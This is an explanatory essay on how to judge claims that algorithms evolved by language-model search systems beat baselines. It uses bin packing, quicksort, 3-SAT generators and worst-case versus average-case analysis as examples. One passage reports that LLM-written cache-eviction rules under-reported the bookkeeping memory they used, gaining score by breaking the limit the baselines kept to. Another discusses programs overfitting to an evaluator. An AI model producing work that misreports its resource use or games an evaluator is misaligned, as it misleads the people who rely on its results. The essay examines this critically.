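# Judging performance claims for AI-generated algorithms: gains on one distribution and gains in the worst case

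## What it means to say that one algorithm beats another

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a computational problem, such as sorting a list of names or planning a delivery route. Computer scientists compare algorithms by proving statements about how they behave, or by running them as programs on some inputs and measuring the results. Since 2023, automated systems have written some of these programs. In these systems, a language model (a neural network trained on text and code) writes thousands of versions of a program, and other software scores each version and keeps the best.

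Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built two of the best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve. Their results are usually comparisons with an older method. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that a scheduling rule from the system recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a 10.4% improvement in routing efficiency at the company FM Logistic over earlier solutions that were already heavily optimised. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), so claims like these no longer come only from research laboratories.

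### Problems, instances and heuristics

A computational problem is a general question, and an instance is one concrete input to it. For example, "pack a list of items into as few boxes as possible" is a problem, and items of sizes 6, 7 and 3 with boxes that hold 10 are an instance. The problem has infinitely many instances, but an experiment covers only a finite number of them. These usually come from a benchmark, which has a scoring rule and either a fixed set of instances or a fixed procedure for generating them.

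Some algorithms are guaranteed to work on every instance. A correct sorting algorithm, for example, can sort any list. But many optimisation problems have no known fast algorithm that always finds the best solution, and most theorists expect that none exists for the large class of problems called NP-hard. Practitioners then use heuristics, which are fast rules that tend to find good solutions but do not guarantee optimal ones. One heuristic can easily do better than another on some instances and worse on others, so comparisons between heuristics need care.

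### The parts of a performance claim

To check a claim that program A beats program B, a reader needs to know the problem, the instances and their sizes, the measure of performance, the baseline (the existing algorithm the new program is compared with) and each program's computing budget. The FM Logistic figure comes with a measure and a baseline, but the announcement omits the number of stops on a route and the running time allowed, so an outsider cannot tell how far the gain would extend to other cases.

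In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give enough detail to fill in every part for one of their results. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to look for better ways of ordering database transactions, which delay one another when they access the same data.

| Part of the claim | The transaction-scheduling result |
|---|---|
| Problem | Order a batch of transactions, all known in advance, so that the whole batch finishes early |
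| Instances | Five workloads from standard database benchmarks |
| Sizes | 500 transactions in each workload |
| Measure | Makespan, the total time to run the batch, in a simulator that counts one time unit per operation |
| Baseline | Shortest Makespan First (SMF), a published rule that builds the schedule greedily |
| Budget | Running time that grows with the square of the number of transactions, against linear growth for SMF |

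The evolved program cut the makespan by 34%. That figure would be misleading without the first and last rows, because the new program sees the whole batch beforehand and takes far longer to decide as batches grow. Cheng and colleagues also ran the search on the online version of the problem, limiting programs to linear time, and the best program it found was SMF itself. The 34% gain is therefore useful to a database that schedules in batches and can wait for the decision, but it is no reason to drop SMF where decisions have to be quick.

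A fair comparison also holds algorithms to the same memory limit. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an attempt to evolve eviction rules for a cache, a small, fast store that has to remove something whenever it fills up. The language model wrote fifty rules, and the search reached apparent improvements of 3% to 5.1% over evicting the oldest object first. But all fifty rules under-reported the memory they used for bookkeeping, so they exceeded the limit that the baselines stayed within, and part of the gain came from this extra memory.

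In *Comparability*, Johnson listed solution quality, running time, memory use and communication bandwidth as measures for comparing algorithms. He cautioned that experimenters test code that is supposed to implement an algorithm, compiled by a particular compiler and run on a particular machine, because they cannot test the algorithm directly. Changing the machine can therefore change a result about speed. It does not change how many boxes a deterministic packing rule uses, so packing is a convenient example here.

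*Benchmarking that Matters* (2025) argues that a performance figure has no scientific meaning apart from the problems it was measured on. It bases this on the No Free Lunch theorems, which established that no optimisation method is superior across all possible problems. The theorems settle little about any single problem, however, because they average over every conceivable objective, including a vast number with no pattern. One packing rule could still be better than another on every possible list of items. Whether a new rule has that kind of advantage has to be determined case by case.

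### How automated systems produce programs

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, and later systems keep its basic loop.

1. A person writes an evaluator, the code that runs a candidate program on chosen instances and returns a score. The person also supplies a starting program, usually a fixed skeleton with one short function for the system to rewrite.
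2. The system draws two earlier versions of that function from its store, with a preference for high scorers, and places them in a prompt in order of score. The language model continues the sequence by writing the next version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version on every instance in its set. If the program exceeds the limits on time or memory, or returns an invalid answer, the system throws it away.
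4. The evaluator combines the scores on the separate instances into one number, for example their mean.
5. The program goes into the store with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used on the order of a million samples from the language model to get their results. To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, they divided their store of programs into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours, the system emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each one from a top program on a surviving island.

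*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison in which FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 to 20 lines using millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Some newer systems, such as the one in *From Search to Signal* (2026), also retrain the language model during the search. In all these systems, the model explores a space of programs and "an evaluator supplies the selection pressure" (*MILP-Evo*, 2026).

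All of that pressure comes from the evaluator's own instances. Write $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for those instances and $s(p, x)$ for the score of program $p$ on instance $x$. If the evaluator takes the mean, then selection runs on

$$F(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(p, x_i).$$

The formula includes only the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, so two programs that do equally well on them receive the same $F$, even if one does badly on all others. (FunSearch is more likely to draw shorter programs from the store, which may work against the most elaborate special-casing.) A mean also allows frequent small gains to outweigh a rare large loss. A packing program that saves two boxes on each of nine lists and wastes ten on the tenth finishes eight boxes ahead.

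Evolved programs may still do well on new inputs, because a rule that succeeds on the evaluator's instances may succeed on others for the same reason. Whoever writes the evaluator can make this more likely. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted constructions that worked for every size of a mathematical problem, they scored each program across a range of sizes. They also found that programs generalised better when the system saw earlier solutions only for small sizes. By contrast, when Cheng and colleagues restricted the evaluator in a cloud-scheduling task to a single pattern of machine availability, the resulting programs did worse on workloads outside the evaluation set.

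Other designs change the set of instances during the search. *RAISE* (2026) keeps adding instances that are hard for the current programs and scores new candidates on the enlarged set. The scores can then reflect more of a program's weaknesses, but a weakness that no instance in the set exposes still doesn't lower its score.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources of a record score: new algorithmic structure, better settings for an old strategy, a recombination of ideas already present in the language model, or overfitting to the evaluator, which means fitting peculiarities of the test that do not recur elsewhere. The final score is a poor guide to which of these has happened, because all of them can produce the same number.

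### Online bin packing

Bin packing is the problem of fitting a list of items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. It has applications in cutting materials to length and assigning jobs to computers. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time. The packer must place each item immediately, without knowing what comes next, and may not move it afterwards. *Fully Dynamic Bin Packing Revisited* (2014) traces both this version and the first algorithm for it to Ullman in 1971.

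That algorithm was First-Fit, which checks the open bins in the order it opened them and puts the item into the first one with enough room. Best-Fit puts the item into the fullest bin that still has room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open one. They are the heuristics people most commonly use for the problem, and are simple enough to follow by hand.

This example uses bins of capacity 10 and the list 6, 7, 3, 2, 2, 5, 5. The table shows where each rule puts each item, with the bin's resulting contents in brackets.

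| Item | First-Fit | Best-Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | opens bin 1 (6) | opens bin 1 (6) |
| 7 | opens bin 2 (7) | opens bin 2 (7) |
| 3 | bin 1 (9) | bin 2 (10) |
| 2 | bin 2 (9) | bin 1 (8) |
| 2 | opens bin 3 (2) | bin 1 (10) |
| 5 | bin 3 (7) | opens bin 3 (5) |
| 5 | opens bin 4 (5) | bin 3 (10) |

The rules first differ at the third item, which has size 3. First-Fit puts it in bin 1 because bin 1 comes first, leaving a gap of 1 that nothing on the list can fill. Best-Fit puts it in bin 2, which it fills exactly. The sizes add up to 30, so every packing needs at least three bins. Best-Fit uses three, and First-Fit uses four.

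Swapping the third and fourth items gives the list 6, 7, 2, 3, 2, 5, 5. First-Fit puts the first 2 into bin 1, fills bin 2 with the 3, fills bin 1 with the other 2, and puts both 5s in bin 3. Best-Fit puts the first 2 into bin 2, because it is fuller than bin 1, and leaves a gap of 1. The 3 then has to go into bin 1, which also leaves a gap of 1. The second 2 opens bin 3, the first 5 joins it, and the last 5 opens bin 4. First-Fit now wins, with three bins to Best-Fit's four.

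Best-Fit and First-Fit both fit the skeleton that Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave to FunSearch. For each arriving item, a short function scores every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Giving higher scores to bins with less remaining space produces Best-Fit, while giving every bin the same score and breaking ties in favor of the earliest bin produces First-Fit. FunSearch started from Best-Fit and rewrote only the scoring function, and on simulated data its rules used fewer bins than either classic rule.

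An evaluator that held only the first of the two lists above would rank Best-Fit ahead of First-Fit, and one that held only the second would reverse the order. FunSearch's evaluator held more and longer lists, but they were also a selection. The announcement of the bin-packing result, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), described the winning program as "adapting to the specifics of the data". *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) criticizes much the same fact, that the comparisons with baselines used the kind of data on which the rules had evolved. "Beats the baseline" can truthfully describe either a program that packs better whatever list arrives or one that suits one set of lists and would lose on the next. How can someone who has only the claim and the program tell which of the two they have?

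## Establish which inputs the claim covers: worst case, average case or a fixed list

A performance claim may cover every input of a given size, the typical input from a named source, or only the inputs that someone tested. In the formulas below, $X_n$ is the set of instances of size $n$, and $c(p, x)$ is the amount of a resource, such as steps or bins, that program $p$ uses on instance $x$.

| Kind of claim | Quantity | Formula |
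|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Highest cost on any instance of size $n$ | $\max_{x \in X_n} c(p, x)$ |
| Average case | Expected cost under a named distribution $D_n$ | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_n}[c(p, x)]$ |
| Fixed list | Mean cost on $m$ particular instances | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(p, x_i)$ |

The 34% gain in transaction scheduling is a fixed-list claim because it is based on five workloads. FunSearch's results on simulated packing lists are estimates of the average case, because a random generator produced the lists. The score $F$ that an evolutionary search optimizes is also a mean over a fixed list of inputs, so any gain in the average or worst case is a side effect.

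Each formula reduces a program's behaviour to one number, which loses information. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, illustrates this with two sorting methods. Merge sort takes about $n \log n$ steps on any list. Insertion sort takes about $n^2$ in general but only about $n$ on a list already in order. Merge sort therefore has the better worst case but is slower on ordered lists.

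In bin packing, the worst-case number of bins for $n$ items is the same for all sensible rules, because $n$ items that each fill more than half a bin need $n$ bins under any method. Theorists therefore divide the number of bins a rule uses by the optimal number for the same list and look for the largest ratio.

### How far apart the worst case and the average can be

Quicksort picks one entry of a list as the pivot, moves the smaller entries in front of it and the larger ones behind it, then sorts each part in the same way. *Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) analyses the simplest version, which always uses the first entry as the pivot.

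If the list is already in order, the first entry is the smallest, so splitting on it leaves one part empty and the other with $n-1$ entries. The next split leaves $n-2$, and so on. The total is $(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 499,500 for a thousand entries.

On a randomly ordered list the expected number is far smaller. Take the entries that rank $i$-th and $j$-th in the final order, with $i < j$. They stay in the same part until the algorithm picks a pivot from among the $j-i+1$ entries that rank from $i$ to $j$. If that pivot is one of the two, the algorithm compares them. If it lies between them, they go into different parts and never meet. Each of the $j-i+1$ entries is equally likely to be that pivot, so the probability of a comparison is $2/(j-i+1)$. The expected total is

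$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{2}{j-i+1},$$

which grows like $n \log n$ and comes to about 11,000 for a thousand entries. A benchmark of shuffled lists would show only this figure, although ordered lists are common in practice.

If quicksort picks its pivots at random, the expected number of comparisons is about 11,000 for every list of a thousand different entries, even one already in order, because the randomness is in the algorithm, not the input. So the meaning of "expected" in a claim depends on whether the average is over inputs or over the algorithm's random choices.

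Solution quality can vary with the input as much as speed can. First-fit decreasing packs a list known in advance by sorting the items from largest to smallest and then applying First-Fit. For example, a list for bins of capacity 100 might have thirty items: six of size 51, six of 27, six of 26 and twelve of 23. First-fit decreasing pairs each 51 with a 27, packs the 26s in threes and the 23s in fours, and uses 11 bins. Nine are enough, because six bins of 51 + 26 + 23 and three of 27 + 27 + 23 + 23 hold everything. Repeating this list many times keeps the ratio of bins used to bins needed at 11/9, and no list gives a worse ratio, apart from an additive constant. But Roughgarden shows that the ratio tends to 1 as the lists grow if the sizes are independent and uniform between zero and a full bin.

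The proof relies on the symmetry of the uniform distribution. In a long uniform list, the largest and smallest items together fill about one bin, as do the second-largest and second-smallest, and so on. A crude rule that sets aside the very largest items and pairs the rest this way is therefore close to optimal. First-fit decreasing never uses more bins than this rule on any list, but the rule is close to optimal only when item sizes are uniform or nearly so.

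### Why a small mean can mislead

Averages of running times have a further problem. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, describe an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on every input of $n$ bits except one, on which it takes $2^n$. There are $2^n$ such inputs, so if all are equally likely, the mean is at most

$$n^2 + 2^n \cdot 2^{-n} = n^2 + 1.$$

Now suppose the algorithm runs on a different kind of machine, which squares its running time. It takes $n^4$ steps on the ordinary inputs and $4^n$ on the bad one, so the mean is at least $4^n \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^n$. For $n = 50$, the mean rises from about 2,500 steps to about $10^{15}$, far more than the square of 2,500, which is about six million.

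The bad input is as rare as before. Complexity theorists usually disregard slowdowns that raise the running time to a fixed power, so they want a definition that treats both versions alike. The median would do so, but it can hide frequent failures. An algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on two thirds of its inputs and $2^n$ on the rest has a small median but still fails a user one time in three.

Leonid Levin's definition, from 1986, takes the mean of a small power of the running time. If $t(x)$ is the running time on input $x$, the algorithm is efficient on average when some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ satisfies

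$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_n}\left[t(x)^{\varepsilon}\right] = O(n),$$

where $O(n)$ means at most a constant multiple of $n$. In the example, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ works for the original algorithm: the ordinary inputs contribute at most $n$, and the bad one contributes $2^{n/2} \cdot 2^{-n}$, which is tiny. For the squared version, $\varepsilon = 1/4$ gives exactly the same two numbers. The definition still rejects the algorithm that is slow on a third of its inputs, because $2^{\varepsilon n}/3$ outgrows every multiple of $n$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

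Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that Levin's condition is equivalent to a trade-off between slowness and rarity. For some $\varepsilon > 0$ and some polynomial $q$, every time limit $T$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}[t(x) \ge T] \le \frac{q(n)}{T^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Inputs that take longer have to be correspondingly rarer. A claim about average speed is therefore more informative if it also gives the slowest runs, though a benchmark can still miss the slowest inputs. At $n = 50$, a thousand random inputs have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of including the bad one, which has probability $2^{-n}$. Bin counts are less prone to this problem because no sensible rule uses more bins than there are items, so such a rare input hardly affects the mean.

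Success rates are ambiguous in a similar way. "Solves 99% of instances" can mean that a program reports failure on the other 1%, or that it returns wrong answers there. Bogdanov and Trevisan define the two cases separately. A user can rely on every answer from the first kind of program, but can't tell from the output which of the second kind's answers are wrong.

### What a hardness result covers

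Bin packing is NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. A fast evolved program that packed nearly every list from a particular generator optimally would not contradict it.

An average-case hardness result states that no efficient algorithm does well on typical instances of a given problem drawn from a given distribution, usually on the condition that something else is hard. Levin proved the first general result of this kind. His problem is to decide whether a given nondeterministic program (one that may try many guesses at once) can accept a given input within a given number of steps. If an efficient algorithm solved it on average for uniformly random inputs, then every problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly) would be easy on average under every distribution that a fast program can sample from. But Levin's problem is artificial, and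 Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledge that the theory has little to offer on natural problems with natural distributions, which are what benchmarks contain.

For a few problems, random instances are provably as hard as the worst ones. The proofs are reductions, which turn a solver for random instances into a solver for all instances. A simple example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find $x$ from $g^x$ modulo a fixed prime, with a suitable fixed $g$. Multiplying $g^x$ by $g^r$ for a random $r$ gives $g^{x+r}$, which is a uniformly random instance whatever the original was. Solving it and subtracting $r$ gives $x$. Since answers are easy to check, a solver that succeeds on a tenth of random instances can solve any instance after about ten random choices of $r$.

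A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In 1996 Ajtai proved that finding short vectors in random lattices from a certain distribution is at least as hard as solving a related lattice problem in the worst case. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on results of this type, because keys are random instances and must be hard to solve.

Nobody has a comparable result for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, such as deciding whether a list fits into $k$ bins. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that one common type of reduction, which fixes all its random instances in advance, cannot provide such a result unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. So for bin packing, no known theorem derives success on all lists from success on random lists.

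Under one distribution, doing well enough on average does imply doing well on every input. This distribution gives each input $x$ a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest description from which a computer can produce $x$. If a program errs on some inputs of length $n$, then "the first input of length $n$ on which this program errs" is a short description of one of them, so that input is fairly probable and the error lowers the program's average score. No algorithm can compute $K(x)$ in general, so the distribution is only of theoretical use. But it suggests looking for weaknesses in inputs that are simple to describe and that a random generator almost never produces, such as the ordered list for quicksort.

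### Between the worst case and the average

Worst-case figures can also be a poor guide to which algorithm to use. The simplex method solves linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. It has long been fast in practice, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time. The ellipsoid method solves the same problems in polynomial time even in the worst case, yet Roughgarden notes that it cannot compete with the simplex method in practice.

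Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explain the simplex method's success with a measure that combines a maximum and an expectation:

$$\max_{x \in X_n} \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[c(p,\; x + \sigma \|x\| r)\right].$$

An imagined opponent picks the worst input $x$, and we then add a random disturbance $r$, with $\sigma$ setting its size relative to $x$. When $\sigma = 0$, this is the worst case. When $\sigma$ is very large, the opponent's choice hardly matters, and the result is something like an average case. Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method takes an expected number of steps that is polynomial in the input's size and in $1/\sigma$. The inputs that make it very slow are therefore isolated, and a small random change to one of them almost always produces an input that the method solves much faster.

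This result explains why the method is fast but does not predict how fast. Its proof includes a bound of $58{,}888{,}678\, n d^3/\sigma^6$ on the expected number of corners in a two-dimensional shadow of the region, for $n$ constraints and $d$ variables. With 1,000 constraints, 100 variables and $\sigma = 0.01$, the bound is about $6 \times 10^{28}$. Smoothed analysis also suits measurements, whose last digits are noisy, better than standard package sizes, which are exact. Real packing lists may therefore have no noise to move them off a bad case.

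For online problems, theorists usually compare an algorithm with the best solution in hindsight. Let $A(I)$ be the number of bins that an online rule uses on list $I$, and $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ the smallest possible number. The absolute competitive ratio is the largest value of $A(I)/\mathrm{OPT}(I)$, or more exactly the supremum. The asymptotic competitive ratio is the infimum of the numbers $R$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

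$$A(I) \le R \cdot \mathrm{OPT}(I) + C \quad \text{for every list } I.$$

The constant keeps short lists from dominating the result. On the list 6, 7, 2, 3, 2, 5, 5 from the previous section, Best-Fit used four bins where three were enough. The ratio is 4/3, but the difference is only one bin, which the constant covers.

### Best-Fit and the limits of online packing

Best-Fit has a competitive ratio of 1.7. The examples that prove the bound tight are intricate, but *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) gives a simpler one that reaches 1.5. With bins of capacity 100, it amounts to a hundred items of size 49 followed by a hundred of size 51. Best-Fit pairs up the 49s in 50 bins and then needs a new bin for every 51, for a total of 150 bins. An optimal packing puts one of each size in every bin and uses 100.

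The loss comes from the order. If the same items arrive shuffled, the 49s and 51s stay roughly in balance, and on long lists Best-Fit comes close to the optimum. In the random-order model, an opponent still chooses the items but chance decides their order, and the random-order ratio is the largest expected ratio over all collections of items. Best-Fit's is at most 1.5 on long lists. *Bin Packing under Random-Order* (2024) lowered that limit by about a billionth and raised the lower bound to 1.144. (For the absolute ratio, which includes short lists, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, raised the lower bound to 1.5.)

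| Setting | Item sizes | Order | Best-Fit's ratio on long lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive ratio | Opponent's choice | Opponent's choice | 1.7 |
| Random order | Opponent's choice | Random | Between 1.144 and just under 1.5 |
| Average case | Random, uniform | Random | 1 |

The ranking of two rules can also reverse between the worst case and the average case. Harmonic, a rule that divides items into size classes and packs each class separately, has a worst-case ratio of about 1.69, slightly better than Best-Fit's. But Kamali and López-Ortiz (2014), in *An All-Around Near-Optimal Solution for the Classic Bin Packing Problem*, put its average-case ratio at around 1.27, against 1 for Best-Fit. They also designed a rule, Refined Harmonic Match, with a ratio of 1.636 in the worst case and 1 on average.

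No online bin-packing rule can achieve a competitive ratio of 1. Suppose $N$ items slightly smaller than half a bin arrive, and the rule leaves a share $u$ of them alone in their bins and pairs the rest, which takes $N(1+u)/2$ bins. The optimum is $N/2$, so if the list ends here, the ratio is $1+u$. If $N$ items slightly larger than half a bin follow, the optimum is $N$. The rule can put $uN$ of the new items in with the lone ones but needs new bins for the others, so it finishes with at least $N(3-u)/2$ bins and a ratio of $(3-u)/2$. Increasing $u$ raises the first ratio and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest at $u = 1/3$, where both are 4/3.

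Longer sequences give stronger lower bounds. Yao reached 3/2 in 1980, and *A new lower bound for classic online bin packing* (Balogh, Békési and colleagues, 2018) reached 1.54278 with a sequence that depends on how the rule packed earlier items. For the upper bound, *A new and improved algorithm for online bin packing* (Balogh, Békési and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule called Advanced Harmonic and proved that its ratio is at most 1.57829. *Tightening the Online Bin Packing Gap from Both Sides* (Martin, 2026) retuned that rule's parameters using exact arithmetic and lowered the bound to 1.5782147, the first improvement in about eight years.

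As of late 2026, the best achievable ratio for a deterministic rule is known to lie between 1.5427809 and 1.5782147. For rules that make random choices, the best known lower bound is 1.5403. Martin also proved that adding more batches of items to the 2018 sequence cannot raise the lower bound unless at least one new item size lies between half a bin and about 0.648 of a bin.

These bounds mean that for every deterministic online packing rule, including evolved ones, there are arbitrarily long lists on which it needs about 54% more bins than the optimum. A benchmark result within a few percent of the optimum therefore cannot describe a rule's worst case.

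### Which conclusions carry over

| Inference | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| From a worst-case bound to the same bound on every average and every list of that size | Yes, because a mean cannot exceed the maximum |
| From a random-order guarantee to items drawn independently from any single distribution | Yes, because such items already arrive in random order |
| From one instance where the program loses to "it does not always win" | Yes |
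| From a good mean on a list to a good mean under the distribution behind it | Only if the list is a large random sample that played no part in producing or choosing the program |
| From a good average to a good worst case | No; quicksort is a counterexample |
| From a better worst case to a better average | No; Harmonic and Best-Fit are a counterexample |
| From a good average under one distribution to a good average under another | Not in general |

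The last inference does hold in a weaker form. If no instance is more than $k$ times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the mean cost under the new source is at most $k$ times the old mean. Levin's theory uses a condition of this kind to carry results from one distribution to another. For long lists, though, even small changes in the item probabilities can make $k$ too large for the bound to be useful. If the new source makes certain item sizes 10% more likely, a list of 100 such items becomes $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as likely.

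### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

The assumptions of Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem are too narrow to support the loose reading that every gain on some inputs has a matching loss on others.

The theorem concerns a finite set of candidate solutions and an objective function that gives each candidate one of a finite set of possible costs. An algorithm examines one candidate at a time, learns its cost, and uses the costs so far to choose the next. It never examines the same candidate twice and has no other information about the function. Its performance depends only on the sequence of costs it finds, so computing time does not count. Igel and Toussaint show in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that all such algorithms perform equally well over a class of functions, with each function counting equally, if and only if the class is closed under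 permutation, meaning that shuffling the costs among the candidates always produces a function in the class.

For example, if three candidates can each have a value of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Once an algorithm has seen the values of two candidates, two functions remain possible, and the third candidate's value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The values already seen give no information about the rest, so no way of choosing the next candidate is better than any other.

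Bin packing does not meet the condition. If the candidates are the possible packings of $n$ items, the packing that puts each item in its own bin uses $n$ bins for every list. Shuffling the bin counts among the packings could give this one a count of three, which no list of more than three items can produce, so the class is not closed under permutation.

Closed classes are rare. With eight candidates and two possible objective values, Igel and Toussaint's counting formula gives 511 closed classes out of roughly $10^{77}$. The problems people care about could still fall in those classes, but Igel and Toussaint add that in real problems similar candidates tend to have similar objective values, and shuffling destroys this pattern. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) found that no-free-lunch theorems hold only in a few extreme cases.

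The theorem doesn't cover online packing rules, because they read item sizes instead of testing complete packings one after another. One packing rule can also improve on another without a matching loss. Refined Harmonic Match has a lower ratio than Harmonic both in the worst case and on average, and first-fit decreasing does at least as well as the pairing rule on every list.

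## Examine how the test instances were made

An average-case result holds under one distribution, which in most benchmarks is set by a short program called the instance generator. The algorithm being tested can raise its score by using any pattern the generated instances share, even if the problem doesn't require that pattern.

| Regularity | Example | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded item sizes | Every item takes up at least 20 of a bin's 100 units | Treat every gap below 20 as waste and avoid leaving one |
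| Fixed dimensions | Every matrix is 4096 by 4096 | Write code that works only for that size |
| Planted solution | The generator picks an answer and builds the instance around it | Look for traces of the answer, or assume that a perfect solution exists |
| Independent parts | Each item is a separate random draw | Rely on totals and proportions that hardly vary between long lists |
| Narrow range of sizes | Every list has 100 to 200 items | Use constants tuned to that length, or a method too slow for longer lists |

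The item sizes in FunSearch's packing lists were drawn independently from uniform or Weibull distributions, so the lists had several of these regularities. The effects of such regularities are easiest to see in satisfiability, where researchers have studied random instance generators for decades.

### Random 3-SAT and its difficulty peak

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three entries each, such as "a or not-b or c", and it is true when every clause has at least one true entry. The problem is NP-complete.

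A generator of uniform random 3-SAT has two settings, the number of variables $n$ and the number of clauses $m$. For each clause, it picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability 1/2. The ratio $\alpha = m/n$ largely determines what the formulas are like. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight patterns of negation makes all three entries false. The expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore

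$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n},$$

which falls below 1 at $\alpha = \ln 2 / \ln(8/7) \approx 5.19$. Above that ratio, long formulas almost never have a solution. In experiments the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable comes earlier. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) lists estimates of the threshold from 4.17 to 4.27, and *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) puts it at about 4.262. At a ratio of 4.27, formulas with 100 variables have about 220,000 solutions on average, yet roughly half have none, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions dominate the mean.

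Random instances are not necessarily hard. Some early generators put each possible entry into a clause with a fixed probability, and their formulas were easy on average. According to *Some Results on Random Mixed SAT Problems* (2023), it was unclear for almost a decade how to produce hard formulas, until in 1991 Cheeseman and colleagues found a spike in difficulty near a ratio of 4.3 clauses to each variable. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) placed the hardest formulas near the satisfiability threshold. It measured difficulty by the median running time of a backtracking search, which sets variables one at a time and undoes choices that lead to a contradiction.

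Random 3-SAT formulas are easy for a backtracking solver when they have few clauses per variable, because solutions are plentiful, and also when they have many, because the search soon runs into contradictions and can stop. Difficulty peaks in between. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) explains the peak as an average over two kinds of formula. As the ratio of clauses to variables rises, satisfiable formulas become harder but rarer, while unsatisfiable ones become easier but more common. A benchmark at ratio 2 can make almost any reasonable backtracking solver look good because solutions are so easy to find there.

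Which solver looks best can also depend on the ratio. In *Random 3-SAT*, Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues ran three solvers on at least 100 random formulas at each setting and measured how the median running time grew with the number of variables.

| Solver | Method | Polynomial growth | Exponential growth | Peak near 4.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | Backtracking search that records the causes of conflicts | Quadratic up to ratio 3.5 | From about 3.8 | Yes |
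| CPLEX | Integer programming | Linear at 1, quadratic at 2, cubic at 2.5 | From about 3 | Yes, but less pronounced |
| CUDD | Compact representation of all solutions at once | Cubic at 0.1 | From 0.5 or below | No |

The growth rates that Coarfa and colleagues report imply that the solvers' ranking reverses between ratios 1 and 3.5, though the study did not set out to rank them. At ratio 1, CPLEX's time grows linearly and GRASP's quadratically, so CPLEX is faster on large enough formulas. At ratio 3.5, GRASP's time still grows quadratically but CPLEX's grows exponentially, so GRASP is faster on large enough formulas. Someone who tested at only one of these ratios would not see the reversal.

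The location of the peak depends on the generator and the task. *Generating Difficult SAT Instances by Preventing Triangles* (2019) changed the generator so that no three variables appear pairwise in different clauses. The peak moved to a much higher ratio, and formulas with at least four clauses per variable were about ten times harder than those from a comparison generator. When the task is to count solutions instead of finding one, *Generation and Prediction of Difficult Model Counting Instances* (2022) found the peak near 1.9 clauses per variable. Gent and Walsh (1996) also found regions away from the peak where problems are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. A median running time does not reflect those rare cases.

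*Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) notes that solvers can often handle formulas from applications with millions of variables but struggle with hard random ones at far smaller sizes. Solver competitions have separate tracks for this reason. YalSAT, a local-search solver, won the uniform-random track in 2017, and Kissat, a different type of solver, won all the main tracks in 2024.

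### Planted solutions

Some solvers can find a solution but can't prove that none exists, so testers need formulas known to have a solution. The simplest way to get them is to pick a secret assignment and keep only random clauses that it satisfies. A program that answers "satisfiable" for every formula would be correct on every instance in such a benchmark.

Building a formula around a secret assignment also helps a program that has to produce a satisfying assignment. For any three variables, the secret assignment rules out one of the eight patterns of negation. The other seven patterns contain 21 literals, 12 of which agree with the secret assignment, so each literal agrees with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. Setting each variable to the sign that occurs more often then gets about 70% of the variables right at a ratio of 4.27 clauses per variable, and about 87% at a ratio of 20. Achlioptas,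 Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, report that practical heuristics solve these formulas efficiently, and that the secret assignment attracts several algorithms more strongly as the ratio increases.

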